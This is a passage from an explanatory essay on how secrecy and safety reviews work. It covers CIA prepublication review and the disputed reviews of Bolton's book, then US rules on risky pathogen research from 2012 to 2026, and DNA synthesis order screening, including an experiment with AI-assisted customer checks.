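2. The board's chair gives copies to the members and to every part of the agency with a stake in the material. If it involves another agency's secrets, the board consults that agency too.
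3. Reviewers look only for classified information. They may not refuse permission solely because a passage embarrasses or criticises the CIA.
4. The board replies in writing, as a general rule within 30 days, though long or complex manuscripts can take longer.
5. The author can ask the board to reconsider, and then has 30 days to appeal to a senior CIA official, who tries to decide within another 30.

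Current employees have less freedom, because the CIA can also stop them from publishing unclassified work that might interfere with their jobs, the agency's functions or foreign relations.

The CIA now says only that manuscripts take "days to months". Burgess, a security writer, reports that the agency has told authors to be prepared for up to a year. In *PrePublication Review*, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimates 30 to 90 business days for long or complex items.

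The 2010 regulation also covers disagreements inside the board. Members give "great weight" to the view of the agency office that the information belongs to. If the chair disagrees with that office's representative, the passage stays out until a more senior official decides. If nobody takes the dispute higher within 15 days, the representative's view prevails, so a cautious office can block a passage without persuading the other members.

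### What the courts allowed

The legal basis for these reviews dates from 1972, when the Fourth Circuit federal appeals court upheld an order requiring Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer, to submit his writing for review. The court would enforce his secrecy agreement only for information that was classified and not already public, and it said the CIA should respond within 30 days. The CIA first demanded 339 cuts from the book he was co-writing, then reduced them to 168 after negotiations. Either the first list included cuts that weren't needed, or the agency gave up passages it still thought were secret.

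In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled against Frank Snepp, who had published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not argue that the book contained classified information. The court still made Snepp hand over his earnings from the book, because skipping the review broke a duty of trust. Authors who skip the review can lose their earnings even if the reviewers would have found nothing to cut.

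Five former officials challenged the whole system in 2019, in a case that became *Edgar v. Haines*. They argued that the rules didn't tell authors clearly what to submit, gave officials "sweeping discretion to suppress speech", and lacked the kind of safeguards courts require of film censors. The trial judge dismissed the case, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit (2021) upheld the dismissal in June 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

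Justia's *Civil Rights Opinion Summaries* reports that the judges found the rules a reasonable way to protect sensitive information. They also found the rules not too vague, because they specified what types of material authors had to submit and what kinds of information reviewers could remove. But the judges were considering the rules as written, before either side had presented evidence about how reviewers used them. They did not decide whether any particular cut was justified or whether two reviewers would make the same cuts, so careful reviewers could still disagree widely under rules clear enough to satisfy the Constitution.

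### Two reviews of Bolton's book

Bolton submitted a manuscript of more than 500 pages on 30 December 2019. Ellen Knight (no connection to the Knight Institute), who ran prepublication review at the National Security Council, found a lot of classified information in it. She and a colleague spent hundreds of hours on the manuscript, and she met Bolton four times, for a total of 14 hours, to work out changes. On 27 April 2020 she told him she had no more changes to request.

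She expected to issue a clearance letter, but White House lawyers told her to wait and blamed the delay on the pandemic. In fact Robert O'Brien, Bolton's successor, had read the manuscript, decided she was wrong and ordered a second review from Michael Ellis, a political appointee. Knight's lawyer, Wainstein (2020), described both reviews in a letter to the lawyers in the case:

| | Knight's review | Ellis's review |
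|---|---|---|
| Dates | 30 December to 27 April | 2 May to 9 June |
| Experience | Her staff completed more than 135 such reviews while she was there | No previous authority to classify information; took the required training the day after he finished |
| Did the reviewer check what the government had already disclosed? | Yes, for every potentially sensitive fact | Apparently not |
| Result | No classified information left | Hundreds of classified passages |

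Lawyers from the White House and the Justice Department suggested to Knight that she and Ellis had a difference of opinion. She replied that Ellis had answered a different question. He had done a classification review, which finds secrets in a government document so that officials can mark and protect it. A prepublication review is supposed to help a private citizen publish without revealing secrets.

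Wainstein illustrates the difference with an imaginary meeting between the president and a foreign leader. The official memo is Top Secret, but the press secretary has told reporters which general topics came up. Knight would let an author mention those topics, because the government has already disclosed them. Ellis would mark them as classified, because they appear in a classified memo.

Four senior intelligence officials besides Ellis gave statements supporting the government's claim that passages were classified. Judge Royce Lamberth examined the secret evidence in private and concluded, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Order* (2020), that Bolton had probably disclosed classified information. He thought it unsurprising that such a book needed several rounds of review by different officers, and he criticised Bolton for sending it to the printer without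 written permission instead of suing. But he refused to stop publication because the publisher had already shipped more than 200,000 copies.

Wainstein objected that Lamberth had seen selected passages without Knight's reasons for clearing them. He accepted that Ellis might have noticed a few real problems, but not hundreds. The two accounts could be compatible, because Lamberth would be right if even one passage was classified, and Knight could still have been right about nearly all the others. Her explanation also accounts for the size of the gap between the two reviews, since a reviewer who ignores earlier disclosures will mark far more text. But her lawyer wrote it to defend her work, and outsiders can't compare the disputed passages.

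Knight also suspected a political motive. She told the government's lawyers that they were suing because the president wanted them to, and by her account several agreed. After she refused to sign a statement for the lawsuit, officials told her that the permanent job they had promised was no longer available. Reviewers who see a colleague lose a promised job this way have a reason to withhold more.

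The Justice Department dropped the lawsuit in June 2021, under a new president, so no court decided which review was better. According to the Associated Press' *Ex-Trump national security adviser Bolton gets 6 months in prison* (2026), a judge sentenced Bolton on 4 December 2026 to six months in prison in a separate case, for sending classified information to relatives. Prosecutors said he had abused his access to secrets for the sake of a book. His guilty plea doesn't show whether Knight was right to clear the text.

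### Bias and noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish two kinds of error in *Noise* (2021). Bias is error in a consistent direction, as when reviewers generally cut too much. Noise is unwanted variation between judgments that should be the same, as when the cuts to a manuscript depend on who reviews it.

Suppose a manuscript has 100 doubtful passages, and a panel with plenty of time and access to every relevant file concludes that 20 of them must go. Five reviewers working separately cut 14, 22, 30, 38 and 46. The average is 30, so the bias is 10 passages too many. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the reviewers differ, is about 11.3, and this is the noise. The two combine in a simple way:

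$$\text{average squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2 = 100 + 128 = 228.$$

Telling all five reviewers to cut 10 fewer passages each would remove the bias, but one would still cut 32 more than another. These errors don't cancel out, because removing a harmless chapter from one book doesn't make up for missing a secret in another.

An agency could measure noise by giving several reviewers the same manuscript and keeping them from conferring. It wouldn't need to know the right answer. It should compare individual passages as well as totals, because two reviewers who each cut 20 passages may have chosen entirely different ones. Managers may underestimate the disagreement. When Kahneman and his colleagues ran such a test at an insurance company, executives expected two underwriters' prices for the same customer to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%.

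Bias is harder to measure because someone has to decide what the correct cuts are, and the panel that decides may share the reviewers' bias. Favouritism is easier to test, because the agency could write two versions of a chapter with the same facts, one praising the agency and one attacking it, and assign them to reviewers at random. If reviewers cut an average of 30 passages from the hostile version and 20 from the friendly one, the hostile tone led to 10 more cuts on average.

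The two reviews of Bolton's book don't show which of these explanations is right, because the reviewers differed in experience, instructions and possibly motive. A better test would give the disputed passages to two randomly chosen groups of career reviewers, one following Knight's method and the other following Ellis's. A large gap between the groups would support Knight's explanation. Wide disagreement among reviewers using the same method would give some support to the lawyers' argument about differences of opinion.

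### What the record shows

Agencies have disagreed about the same text. In 2011 the FBI cleared a book by Ali Soufan, a former agent who had questioned al-Qaeda suspects and opposed the CIA's brutal interrogations. The CIA then demanded extensive cuts, including the words "I" and "me" in an account of one interrogation and part of his televised Senate testimony. In 2020, after he sued, the CIA let him restore much of what it had removed.

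When agencies disagree, the strictest may win. An author whose manuscript went to the State Department, the CIA, the Defense Department and the National Security Council complained in The Foreign Service Journal (2014) that the State Department would not overrule another agency's objection, however ridiculous. If any agency can block a passage, random errors by individual agencies add up to a bias toward withholding. For example, if each of four agencies has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless passage, the chance that it is blocked is about 34%. The advantage is that a real secret seldom gets through. If each agency independently spots 80% of secrets, all four would miss only 0.16% of them.

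Authors also complain that the CIA treats its critics more harshly. José Rodriguez, a former CIA official who defended the interrogations, published an approved account of them in 2012, and that year the agency began an internal investigation into whether its board was censoring critics. Mark Fallon, a plaintiff in the *Edgar* case, had written a critical book, and he alleged, according to the Free Speech Center, that reviewers made cuts to spare the CIA embarrassment. These comparisons suggest unequal treatment, but a friendly author may also know better what to leave out, or may have written about less sensitive events.

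The Knight Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued for records and obtained thousands of pages from agencies including the CIA, the FBI and the NSA. Records like these can show how long a review took and what the reviewers objected to, but usually not what another reviewer would have done with the same manuscript. Measuring noise requires that comparison.

### When different answers are right

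The CIA says a decision depends heavily on context, the type of content and what the government has already released, so it judges each submission separately. In March, a reviewer might rightly remove the name of a country that hosted a secret base. If the president mentions the base in June, another reviewer can rightly approve the same sentence in July. The decision can also depend on who the author is. The CIA's 2010 regulation lets the board stop a former officer from citing a newspaper report that anyone else could cite, because the officer's citation might confirm that the report is true.

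These are good reasons, but they don't explain every disagreement. Five days after Knight finished, Ellis began reviewing the text she had approved, and few facts can have become secret again in that time. An agency can also use context to excuse almost any inconsistency if its reviewers don't record their reasons. A fair test would give reviewers the same manuscript and the same file of official disclosures on the same day, so that context and timing could not explain any remaining differences.

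A dispute that became news in June 2026 is partly about what counts as already public. Zachary Young, a former CIA officer, wants to publish a book about winning a defamation case against CNN, in which his past work for the agency came up. In early July, *CIA Demands Navy Vet Delete Entire Manuscript for Book* (Fondacaro, 2026) reported that the CIA's "Author Review Office" had told Young and his publisher to delete the manuscript. Later that month, *CIA Issues Contradictory Letters Shooting Down CNN Defamation Tell-All Book* (Fondacaro, 2026) reported Young's claim that the agency had since sent him contradictory letters. Both articles appeared on NewsBusters, a conservative site that takes Young's side.

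The CIA's complaint was partly about procedure. It reminded Young that he needed approval before sharing a draft with anyone not bound by the same agreement. The harder issue is whether the trial made his CIA work public. The agency tells authors to rely only on information the government has officially released, so a broadcast trial may not be enough. But Young says the CIA's own public affairs director told CNN about his connection to the agency. If that counts as an official release, the CIA has little reason to make him remove that connection.

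## Is it better to ban listed categories or to judge each case?

Reviewers who read the same manuscript can disagree about hundreds of passages. A fixed list would remove much of that disagreement, because people can usually agree on whether something is on it. But whoever writes the list has to foresee what will be dangerous. American policy on dual-use biology has combined lists and judgment in different ways since 2004. In July 2026 the government banned federal funding for a class of research but left much of the definition of that class to judgment.

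### When a list is worth writing

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the law professor Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when someone works out what the law requires. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule because lawmakers set the number in advance, while a ban on driving at "excessive" speed is a standard because a court decides what counts as excessive after the police stop a driver. A rule takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work each time someone uses it, since drivers have to guess what a court will think and the court has to decide. Rules therefore suit things that happen often and in much the same way, and standards suit rare or varied ones.

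In research policy, a hazard list is a rule and case-by-case judgment applies a standard. Suppose a list takes 20,000 hours to write and one hour to apply to each project, while a general test takes 2,000 hours to write and ten to apply. The list saves nine hours per project, so it pays for itself after 2,000 projects. More generally, it is cheaper when the number of projects $n$ satisfies

$$n > \frac{W_L - W_J}{a_J - a_L - e},$$

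where $W$ is the cost of writing, $a$ is the cost of applying, and $L$ and $J$ stand for list and judgment. The last term, $e$, is the average cost per project of the extra mistakes the list causes. If those mistakes cost the equivalent of five hours per project, the list needs 4,500 projects to pay for itself. If they cost ten, it never does. But $e$ can also be negative, because hurried or frightened reviewers make mistakes that a list would prevent.

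Kaplow also warned against assuming that rules are crude and standards are subtle. A rule can have dozens of exceptions, and an official can apply a standard by asking one simple question.

### From seven experiments to 15 agents

In 2004, Fink's committee listed seven types of experiment that experts should discuss before anyone did them or published them in full. These experiments would make a vaccine ineffective, make a microbe resistant to useful drugs, make it more harmful, help it spread, let it infect new species, help it escape detection or help someone turn it into a weapon. The list covered every microbe but banned nothing, so experts still had to judge each experiment.

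The government released a narrower version as policy on 29 March 2012, the day the NSABB met to reconsider the H5N1 papers. It covered 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment, according to the health department, HHS. The categories were close to Fink's, but officials dropped weaponisation and added two others, making a population more susceptible to an agent and recreating an extinct one. The policy applied only to projects that involved both a listed agent and a listed effect. Reviewers then asked whether someone could directly misapply the results. *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) aimed to preserve the benefits of research while minimising misuse, so reviewers usually responded to a worrying project by adding precautions.

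Medical Xpress (2014) reported that officials had checked a few hundred projects on the 15 agents and found that only a handful needed special attention. The agent list quickly excluded nearly all of biology from this review, and officials then cleared most of the remaining projects by judging them individually. But the list also excluded David Evans's horsepox project, no matter how dangerous anyone thought it was.

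In 2017 the government lifted a three-year ban on funding for experiments that could make viruses such as influenza, SARS and MERS more dangerous, and added an extra review for such grants, according to The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017). Reviewers considered whether a project was likely to produce a pathogen that could spread widely among people and make them seriously ill, rather than relying on a list of agents. The review could catch a virus nobody had listed, but only if the funding agency noticed the possibility and sent the project to the reviewers.

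The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) combined listed categories with case-by-case judgment. According to Virginia Tech's *Research Categories applicable to the U.S. Government Policy for Oversight*, Category 1 still required both a listed agent and a listed outcome, but the agents now included many in Risk Group 3, a safety class for microbes that cause serious but often treatable disease. Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential.

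COGR, a university association, complained that the policy "vastly expands" the number of agents and experiments that needed review. The government also published 85 pages of guidance (Fera, 2024, *OSTP Issues New Dual Use, Pathogen Research Policy*), which shows how much work detailed rules take. But Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that the policy was much clearer and more specific than the old guidance, and gave it an A minus.

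The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that it was unclear whether the older policies still applied in the meantime. The replacement, dated 20 July 2026, came more than ten months late.

### What the 2026 policy bans

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. A project falls under the ban if it meets three conditions:

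1. It involves a biological agent, which means almost any microbe, infectious material or toxin that can harm a living thing, spoil food or damage equipment. Bread mould qualifies.
2. It seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. They nearly repeat the seven effects of 2012: more harm, weaker immunity or vaccines, resistance to treatment or detection, easier spread, new hosts, a more susceptible population, and the return of an extinct agent.
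3. It "could result in significant negative societal consequences", meaning substantial damage to something like public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. One example is a surge in hospital admissions that stops the health system from working properly. The damage can include an information hazard, so reviewers may count the danger of publishing the results.

The policy drops the list of agents but keeps a list of outcomes, so the White House's description of it as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one is only partly true. The policy also names one creation, mirror organisms, which would be microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules.

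Without an agent list, the scope of the ban depends mostly on the third condition. A scientist who makes bread mould slightly hardier has increased the stability of a biological agent, and only the lack of serious consequences keeps the project out of the ban. But the policy doesn't define how likely those consequences must be. It defines "has the potential" as a non-trivial likelihood, which excludes outcomes that experts consider possible but highly unlikely. The third condition is worded "could result" instead, so a reader can't tell whether a one-in-10,000 chance of an epidemic counts.

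It is also unclear how much a project's benefits should count. The definition is about harm, and the policy states that in some clear cases nobody should do such research "in any circumstance". A footnote adds that reviewers should weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against its possible harm. A generous reviewer could use the footnote to allow many vaccine projects that meet the definition, while a strict one could allow none of them.

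A funding ban also differs from redacting a paper because it withholds a finding before even the scientists know what it is.

### The new review body

If it's unclear whether a project meets the definition, the scientist and a committee at the research institution must assess its risks and benefits and plan how to keep it outside the ban before it can get federal money. An independent third-party review body then makes a recommendation to the funding agency. The body should finish within 90 days "to the extent practicable", and the project waits if it takes longer. An expedited review, for an emergency or a matter critical to national security, should finish within 30 days.

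NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote that funders could no longer grade their own work, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. One body will now serve every agency, and it must publish its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. This partly addresses the old complaint that the NIH both funded research and ran the board that judged it. But the funding agencies set up the new body, government officials can sit on it, and it only gives advice.

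Most projects will never reach the body, because scientists first declare in writing whether their own work might fall under the policy. Each year the body may audit up to 25% of the declarations that work falls outside the policy, chosen at random. If it audited the full 25% and always detected a false declaration when it audited one, a laboratory that made one false declaration a year for five years would have about a 76% chance of being caught. That would deter deliberate lying, but the policy sets no minimum number of audits, so the body could audit none.

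The penalties apply to honest mistakes too. A scientist who fails to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result may lose current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and so may the institution. Neither is punished for dropping a valuable project out of caution, so both have the same bias towards caution as officials who classify documents. Audits of negative declarations can't correct that bias, because they don't cover projects that scientists never propose.

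#### Work done only on a computer

The White House's policy on high-risk life sciences research doesn't prohibit purely computational work, even when scientists use software to design new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that, instead of prohibiting the computational work, the White House will convene officials from several agencies to monitor advances where AI and biology meet.

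This boundary is easy to apply, and it spares a great deal of harmless modelling. But it rests on the assumption that the danger begins in the laboratory. A team could publish a dangerous design without planning to build it, and someone else could use it. The policy counts information hazards among the possible consequences of laboratory work, but it doesn't ban computational work that creates the same hazard.

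#### What has taken effect

Agencies had 90 days to set up the review body and 120 to issue guidance to research institutions. Counted from the policy's date, those deadlines were 18 October and 17 November 2026. Huxiu gives 26 October for the review body, which is 90 days after the policy became public on 28 July. Another part of the policy gives agencies 180 days for their guidance, which would be mid-January 2027. Universities also have 180 days to set up their committees.

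Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, still listed the policy under future changes when its latest dated entry was from 16 November. It included no NIH guidance under the policy and didn't mention the review body. This doesn't prove that the body doesn't exist, and guidance issued on the last day would have come too late for the list. The delay matters because NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps earlier suspensions in place until both the guidance and the review body are ready.

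### One project under three policies

Imagine a bacterium that causes a serious lung infection, and a university laboratory that wants federal money to study it. The bacterium is on the longer list of agents from 2024 but isn't one of the 15 listed in 2012. Doctors treat the infection with three drugs, one of which has stopped working in some patients. The laboratory wants to know why, and expects some of its bacteria to become resistant to that drug during the study.

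| Question | 2012 policy | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover the bacterium? | No | Yes | Yes, as it covers almost any harmful microbe |
| Does it cover drug resistance? | Yes, but only for the 15 agents | Yes | Yes |
| What must someone judge? | Nothing | Could someone misuse the results to pose a significant threat? | Could the work have significant negative societal consequences? |
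| What happens if the answer is yes? | Does not arise | The laboratory agrees a plan to reduce the risk, and the funder decides whether to approve it | No federal funding |
| What happens if the answer is no? | Does not arise | Funding as usual | Funding as usual |

The 2012 policy gives a quick and predictable answer, but the answer would be the same even if the bacterium spread like measles. Under the other two policies, the answer depends on the reviewer. One reviewer might note that two drugs still work and that the infection spreads slowly, while another might imagine a resistant strain escaping and filling hospital wards. In 2024 the reviewer's judgment would have determined whether the laboratory needed a special plan, which The Dispatch says the agency, the researchers and their institution work out together. In 2026 it determines whether the project can receive federal money.

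A reviewer who is unsure can send the project to the new body, which might suggest that the laboratory study only bacteria that were already resistant when doctors collected them. Judging each case, instead of checking it against a list, lets a reviewer change a project as well as accept or reject it.

### The tuberculosis projects

Applying a list of outcomes to every microbe led US officials to suspend tuberculosis studies. In June 2025, after Trump's order, NIH (2025) announced that it would end some projects and suspend others. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for better treatment of tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among more than 40 suspended. Officials had flagged 12 of the 22 under the clause on resistance and detection. According to the group, most of the suspended studies used common techniques to learn how the bacterium resists drugs,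 survives treatment or evades the immune system, and some aimed to weaken it.

According to the NIH's account in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, staff at its infectious-disease institute identified the projects that might fit the definition, but "inappropriately made an assessment" of which ones did and shortened the list. Matthew Memoli, the NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. Treatment Action Group cites a *Washington Post* report that his order added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers had considered safe.

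Memoli's order is defensible as a short precaution, because a pause is reversible and an institute that funds research has some interest in clearing it. But in September 2026 Huxiu reported that 40 projects were still suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists don't usually expect it to cause a dangerous outbreak, but it already kills about 1.3 million people a year. If the suspended work would eventually have led to a drug that prevented 1% of those deaths, each month of delay would mean about 1,100 more deaths. Nobody knows whether any of the projects would have done that, but the pause has lasted more than a year and is no longer a small precaution.

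Case-by-case judgment was not to blame for this. The NIH staff had judged the cases, but their superiors set those judgments aside and included everything that might match the definition. The army also read its 1946 classification guide literally.

### Is the new wording too vague?

Lipsitch was much less happy with the 2026 policy than with its predecessor. He told *Science* that the ways officials might apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). His criticism carries more weight because he favours tighter controls. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy was meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general. She also pointed out that scientists do experiments because they can't always predict the results.

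The American Society for Microbiology objected to the policy's breadth as well as its wording. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, it warned that shutting down such broadly defined research would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. The government replies, on a page from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), that it doesn't intend to impede basic or applied research and that the policy allows the development of essential medical products. That may reassure a vaccine company, but a scientist still has to sign a declaration without knowing how a reviewer will interpret "could result".

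The best argument for the open wording is that agent lists miss new hazards. Nobody in 2012 could have put mirror organisms on a list of existing agents, and European export controls omitted H7N9 when Fouchier wanted to study it. Lists are also slow to change. Carrie Wolinetz, a former NIH policy official, told the Senate that each of the earlier American policies was a reaction to the obvious threat of its time and took years to develop, which she meant partly as praise, since none was hasty (Wolinetz 2024). A list written that way is likely to cover past threats better than new ones.

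This is a good reason to cover unlisted agents, but a much weaker reason to ban research on them under a vague test. Suppose reviewers wrongly decide that 5% of harmless projects could have serious consequences. If those projects must write a safety plan that takes 40 hours, the average loss is two hours per harmless project. If they are banned, and each would have involved 10,000 hours of work, the average loss is 500 hours. Vague wording is therefore much less tolerable when a mistake ends the research than when it adds paperwork. A supporter of the ban could argue that preventing one pandemic would outweigh losing thousands of projects. That may be right, but whether it justifies the ban depends on how often the ban stops a project that would have caused a pandemic, and the policy doesn't require anyone to estimate this.

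### Combining the two

Lists fail when the danger comes from something the people who wrote them didn't foresee, or when a listed name makes harmless work look dangerous. Better reviewers can't fix either problem if they are only allowed to check the list. Case-by-case judgment fails when people can't predict the decision, when reviewers disagree, or when someone with power over the reviewers wants a particular answer. Bad judgments are also harder for outsiders to spot than misapplied lists, which they can check themselves.

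In a mixed design, reviewers use a list to sort the easy cases and judge the rest individually. Suppose they spend an hour on a quick check of each of 10,000 proposals and send 200 to a full review that takes 50 hours per proposal. That takes 20,000 hours, compared with 500,000 if every proposal got a full review. A second list could name work that scientists may do without asking, such as standard studies of treatable, slow-spreading diseases. An open-ended clause would still let reviewers call in an unlisted project that worried them, but they would have to explain why.

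The 2012 and 2024 policies partly combined the two approaches, since reviewers judged each case the lists caught. A bill published by Rep. Morgan Griffith's office would go further by letting a board add new categories to a list by majority vote and publish them in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Scientists would then know about a new restriction before writing a proposal, and Congress wouldn't need to pass another law each time biology changed.

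The 2026 review body could achieve some of this without a new law, because it has to write its own criteria and report publicly each year on its recommendations. If it explained why it had cleared one tuberculosis study and stopped another, rather than publishing only totals, scientists could follow precedent instead of guessing, and repeated judgments would gradually turn into rules. The random audits could also help by showing how often scientists overlook a danger and which kinds of project they misjudge. The body could then add those kinds to its criteria and stop reviewing the kinds that always prove harmless.

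## How does DNA order screening divide the work between software and people?

Companies that make DNA to order have combined hazard lists with human judgment for about 20 years. A scientist sends in a genetic sequence, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. Software checks the orders first, and people review the few it flags. These companies handle far more requests than the NSABB did, and researchers have measured some of their errors, so they are a useful precedent for an AI system that has to decide which questions to answer.

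### Why companies check orders

Most synthetic DNA goes into ordinary work such as developing vaccines and diagnostic tests. But in 2002, scientists in New York State made infectious poliovirus using only genetic material they had ordered, and one of them called the work a warning about terrorism. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how, in 2006, a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA and had it sent to a house in London.

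Companies also feared that an innocent-looking order could involve them in a felony. A 2004 US law made it a crime to make smallpox virus without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years in prison. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably included the related virus used in smallpox vaccine.

IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* points out that an order is a convenient place to check because it shows both what someone wants and who wants it. Sceptics reply that an attacker could get a pathogen in other ways and would still need skills that no company sells, and some consider screening largely for show. Even they have little reason to object if screening puts almost no burden on honest customers, so much of the argument is about how large that burden is.

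### One order, from request to delivery

Suppose a vaccine laboratory orders a gene for a protein on the surface of a regulated virus. The manufacturer belongs to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), which five companies founded in 2009, and follows its protocol:

1. Software compares the sequence with the consortium's database of regulated pathogens and with public databases of known genes. The closest match is the regulated virus, so the software flags the order.
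2. A trained reviewer decides whether the match matters. Dangerous microbes share many harmless genes with ordinary ones, but this gene really does come from the virus, so the reviewer asks for further checks on the customer.
3. The company has already checked the laboratory's name against government lists of barred buyers, as it does for everyone. Now it confirms independently that the laboratory exists and does this kind of work, and asks what the gene is for.
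4. The answers fit the laboratory's published research, so the company ships the gene and keeps a record for at least eight years.

If the customer couldn't explain the order, the company would refuse it. Under US guidance, companies should contact the FBI when they can't resolve a concern.

In the summer of 2009 two large manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed screening orders without a human reviewer, using software that would compare each order with a prepared list of dangerous sequences. This would have been faster and cheaper, but critics said it would catch less than the methods many firms already used. The two companies withdrew the idea by September, and that November they helped found the IGSC, whose protocol requires a human expert to review possible pathogen and toxin orders.

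### How much work reaches people?

Published estimates of the flag rate differ several-fold. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* put it at about 5% of orders in 2024, and said that reviewing one flag could take several hours. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2026) reported a much lower rate for SecureDNA, a newer screening system. In anonymised orders for more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces from providers in the United States, Europe and China, SecureDNA matched only 0.85% of sequences to a controlled organism or a human virus.

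If each review takes three hours, 1,000 orders would require about 150 hours of review at the first rate and 26 at the second. The comparison is rough because one study counted orders and the other counted sequences.

Most of SecureDNA's matches were not dangerous. About half came from unregulated human viruses, which some companies had asked to be told about. Others, amounting to 0.133% of all sequences screened, were benign genes from regulated microbes. The remaining matches, including any hazardous ones, made up about 0.26% of all sequences, or some 400 in 150,000.

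The US standards agency, NIST, helped develop a test for screening software, and the test allows more false alarms than missed hazards. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (2025) describes a test set of 200 hazardous and 200 harmless sequences. To pass, a tool must catch 95% of the hazardous sequences and classify 75% of the whole set correctly. A tool that caught 190 hazards could therefore wrongly flag 90 harmless sequences and still pass. That would be intolerable if every flag meant a refusal, but here a flag only means that someone takes a second look. Real tools usually flag fewer than 5% of sequences, so either they do far better than the pass mark or ordinary orders are easier to judge than the test.

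#### What a second look costs

Screening software is cheap compared with human reviewers, according to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026). The price of DNA keeps falling but the cost of skilled labour does not, so review takes up a growing share of what a customer pays. This is hardest on small companies because they have fewer sales to spread the cost over.

Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, cite a cost of £0.95 per gene-length order for checking that customers are legitimate. Their own experiment looked at customers who had ordered sequences of concern, meaning sequences that could help someone cause harm. According to the summary in *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026), checking one such customer took $14.04 worth of a person's time, or about 16 minutes at the $54 an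 hour the researchers assumed. The £0.95 figure is probably an average over many orders that need no such check. The "several hours" in the 2024 estimate also includes working out whether the sequence is dangerous.

In the experiment, five AI models and human screeners checked 41 customer profiles. The best model passed 90% of the checks, and the people passed about 80%. The cost fell to $1.18 per customer when a person read the model's report. The sample was small, and the models made more mistakes on some groups than others. For example, they missed more warning signs when checking the email addresses of Chinese customers, largely because researchers in China more often use personal accounts. Acelas and colleagues would still have a person decide whether to ship or refuse an order.

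#### Do reviewers miss things?

In 2024 three researchers reported that 36 of 38 companies had been willing to fill a test order that the researchers thought should have raised an alarm. The IGSC called the study misleading, saying its members had screened correctly and knew the orders came from prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). One of the researchers, Kevin Esvelt, founded the organisation behind SecureDNA and so had an interest in showing that existing methods were weak.

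If the consortium is right, the test measured how much companies trust a well-known institution. That trust is usually reasonable, but it gives little protection against an insider such as the army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters.

Kane and Parker (2024), in *Screening State of Play*, interviewed 18 organisations and found that their screening methods varied in sensitivity, which they attributed to the lack of standard oversight. None of these studies counts the honest customers whom companies refused or who gave up because of the questions, so nobody can say how much wrongful withholding the system causes.

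### Who gets to see the orders and the list?

A customer's order can reveal a valuable invention, and many companies promise by contract not to show it to others. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* gives this as a reason companies prefer to screen in-house. The hazard list is sensitive too, because a complete list of dangerous sequences would guide attackers. Tolman's committee had the same worry about its list of atomic secrets. The three main approaches deal with these problems differently.

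Under the IGSC protocol's shared rules, members use a common database but run their own checks and employ their own experts, so orders stay inside the company. The quality of the screening therefore depends on each company's staff and software.

SecureDNA, which began at MIT in 2019, uses better technology to pursue the 2009 goal of automating the process, and it aims to produce fewer false alarms. It compares encrypted versions of the order and the hazard database, so SecureDNA doesn't learn what the customer ordered and the DNA company can't read the database. But a customer who gets a puzzling result can't check the database to see why.

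The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), launched in 2024, offers free, open-source screening software called the Common Mechanism. Small companies can use it without buying a commercial product, and outsiders can inspect how it works. Attackers can inspect it too, so it has to remain useful even against people who understand it.

Some secrecy about the system as a whole may also help. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for Sentinel Bio, want policies to leave attackers unsure which companies might let an order through. They also want access to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers, and 90% of companies to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. These goals conflict to some extent, since a company that published its test results would help honest buyers and regulators but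 might also help attackers choose where to place an order.

### How the rules changed

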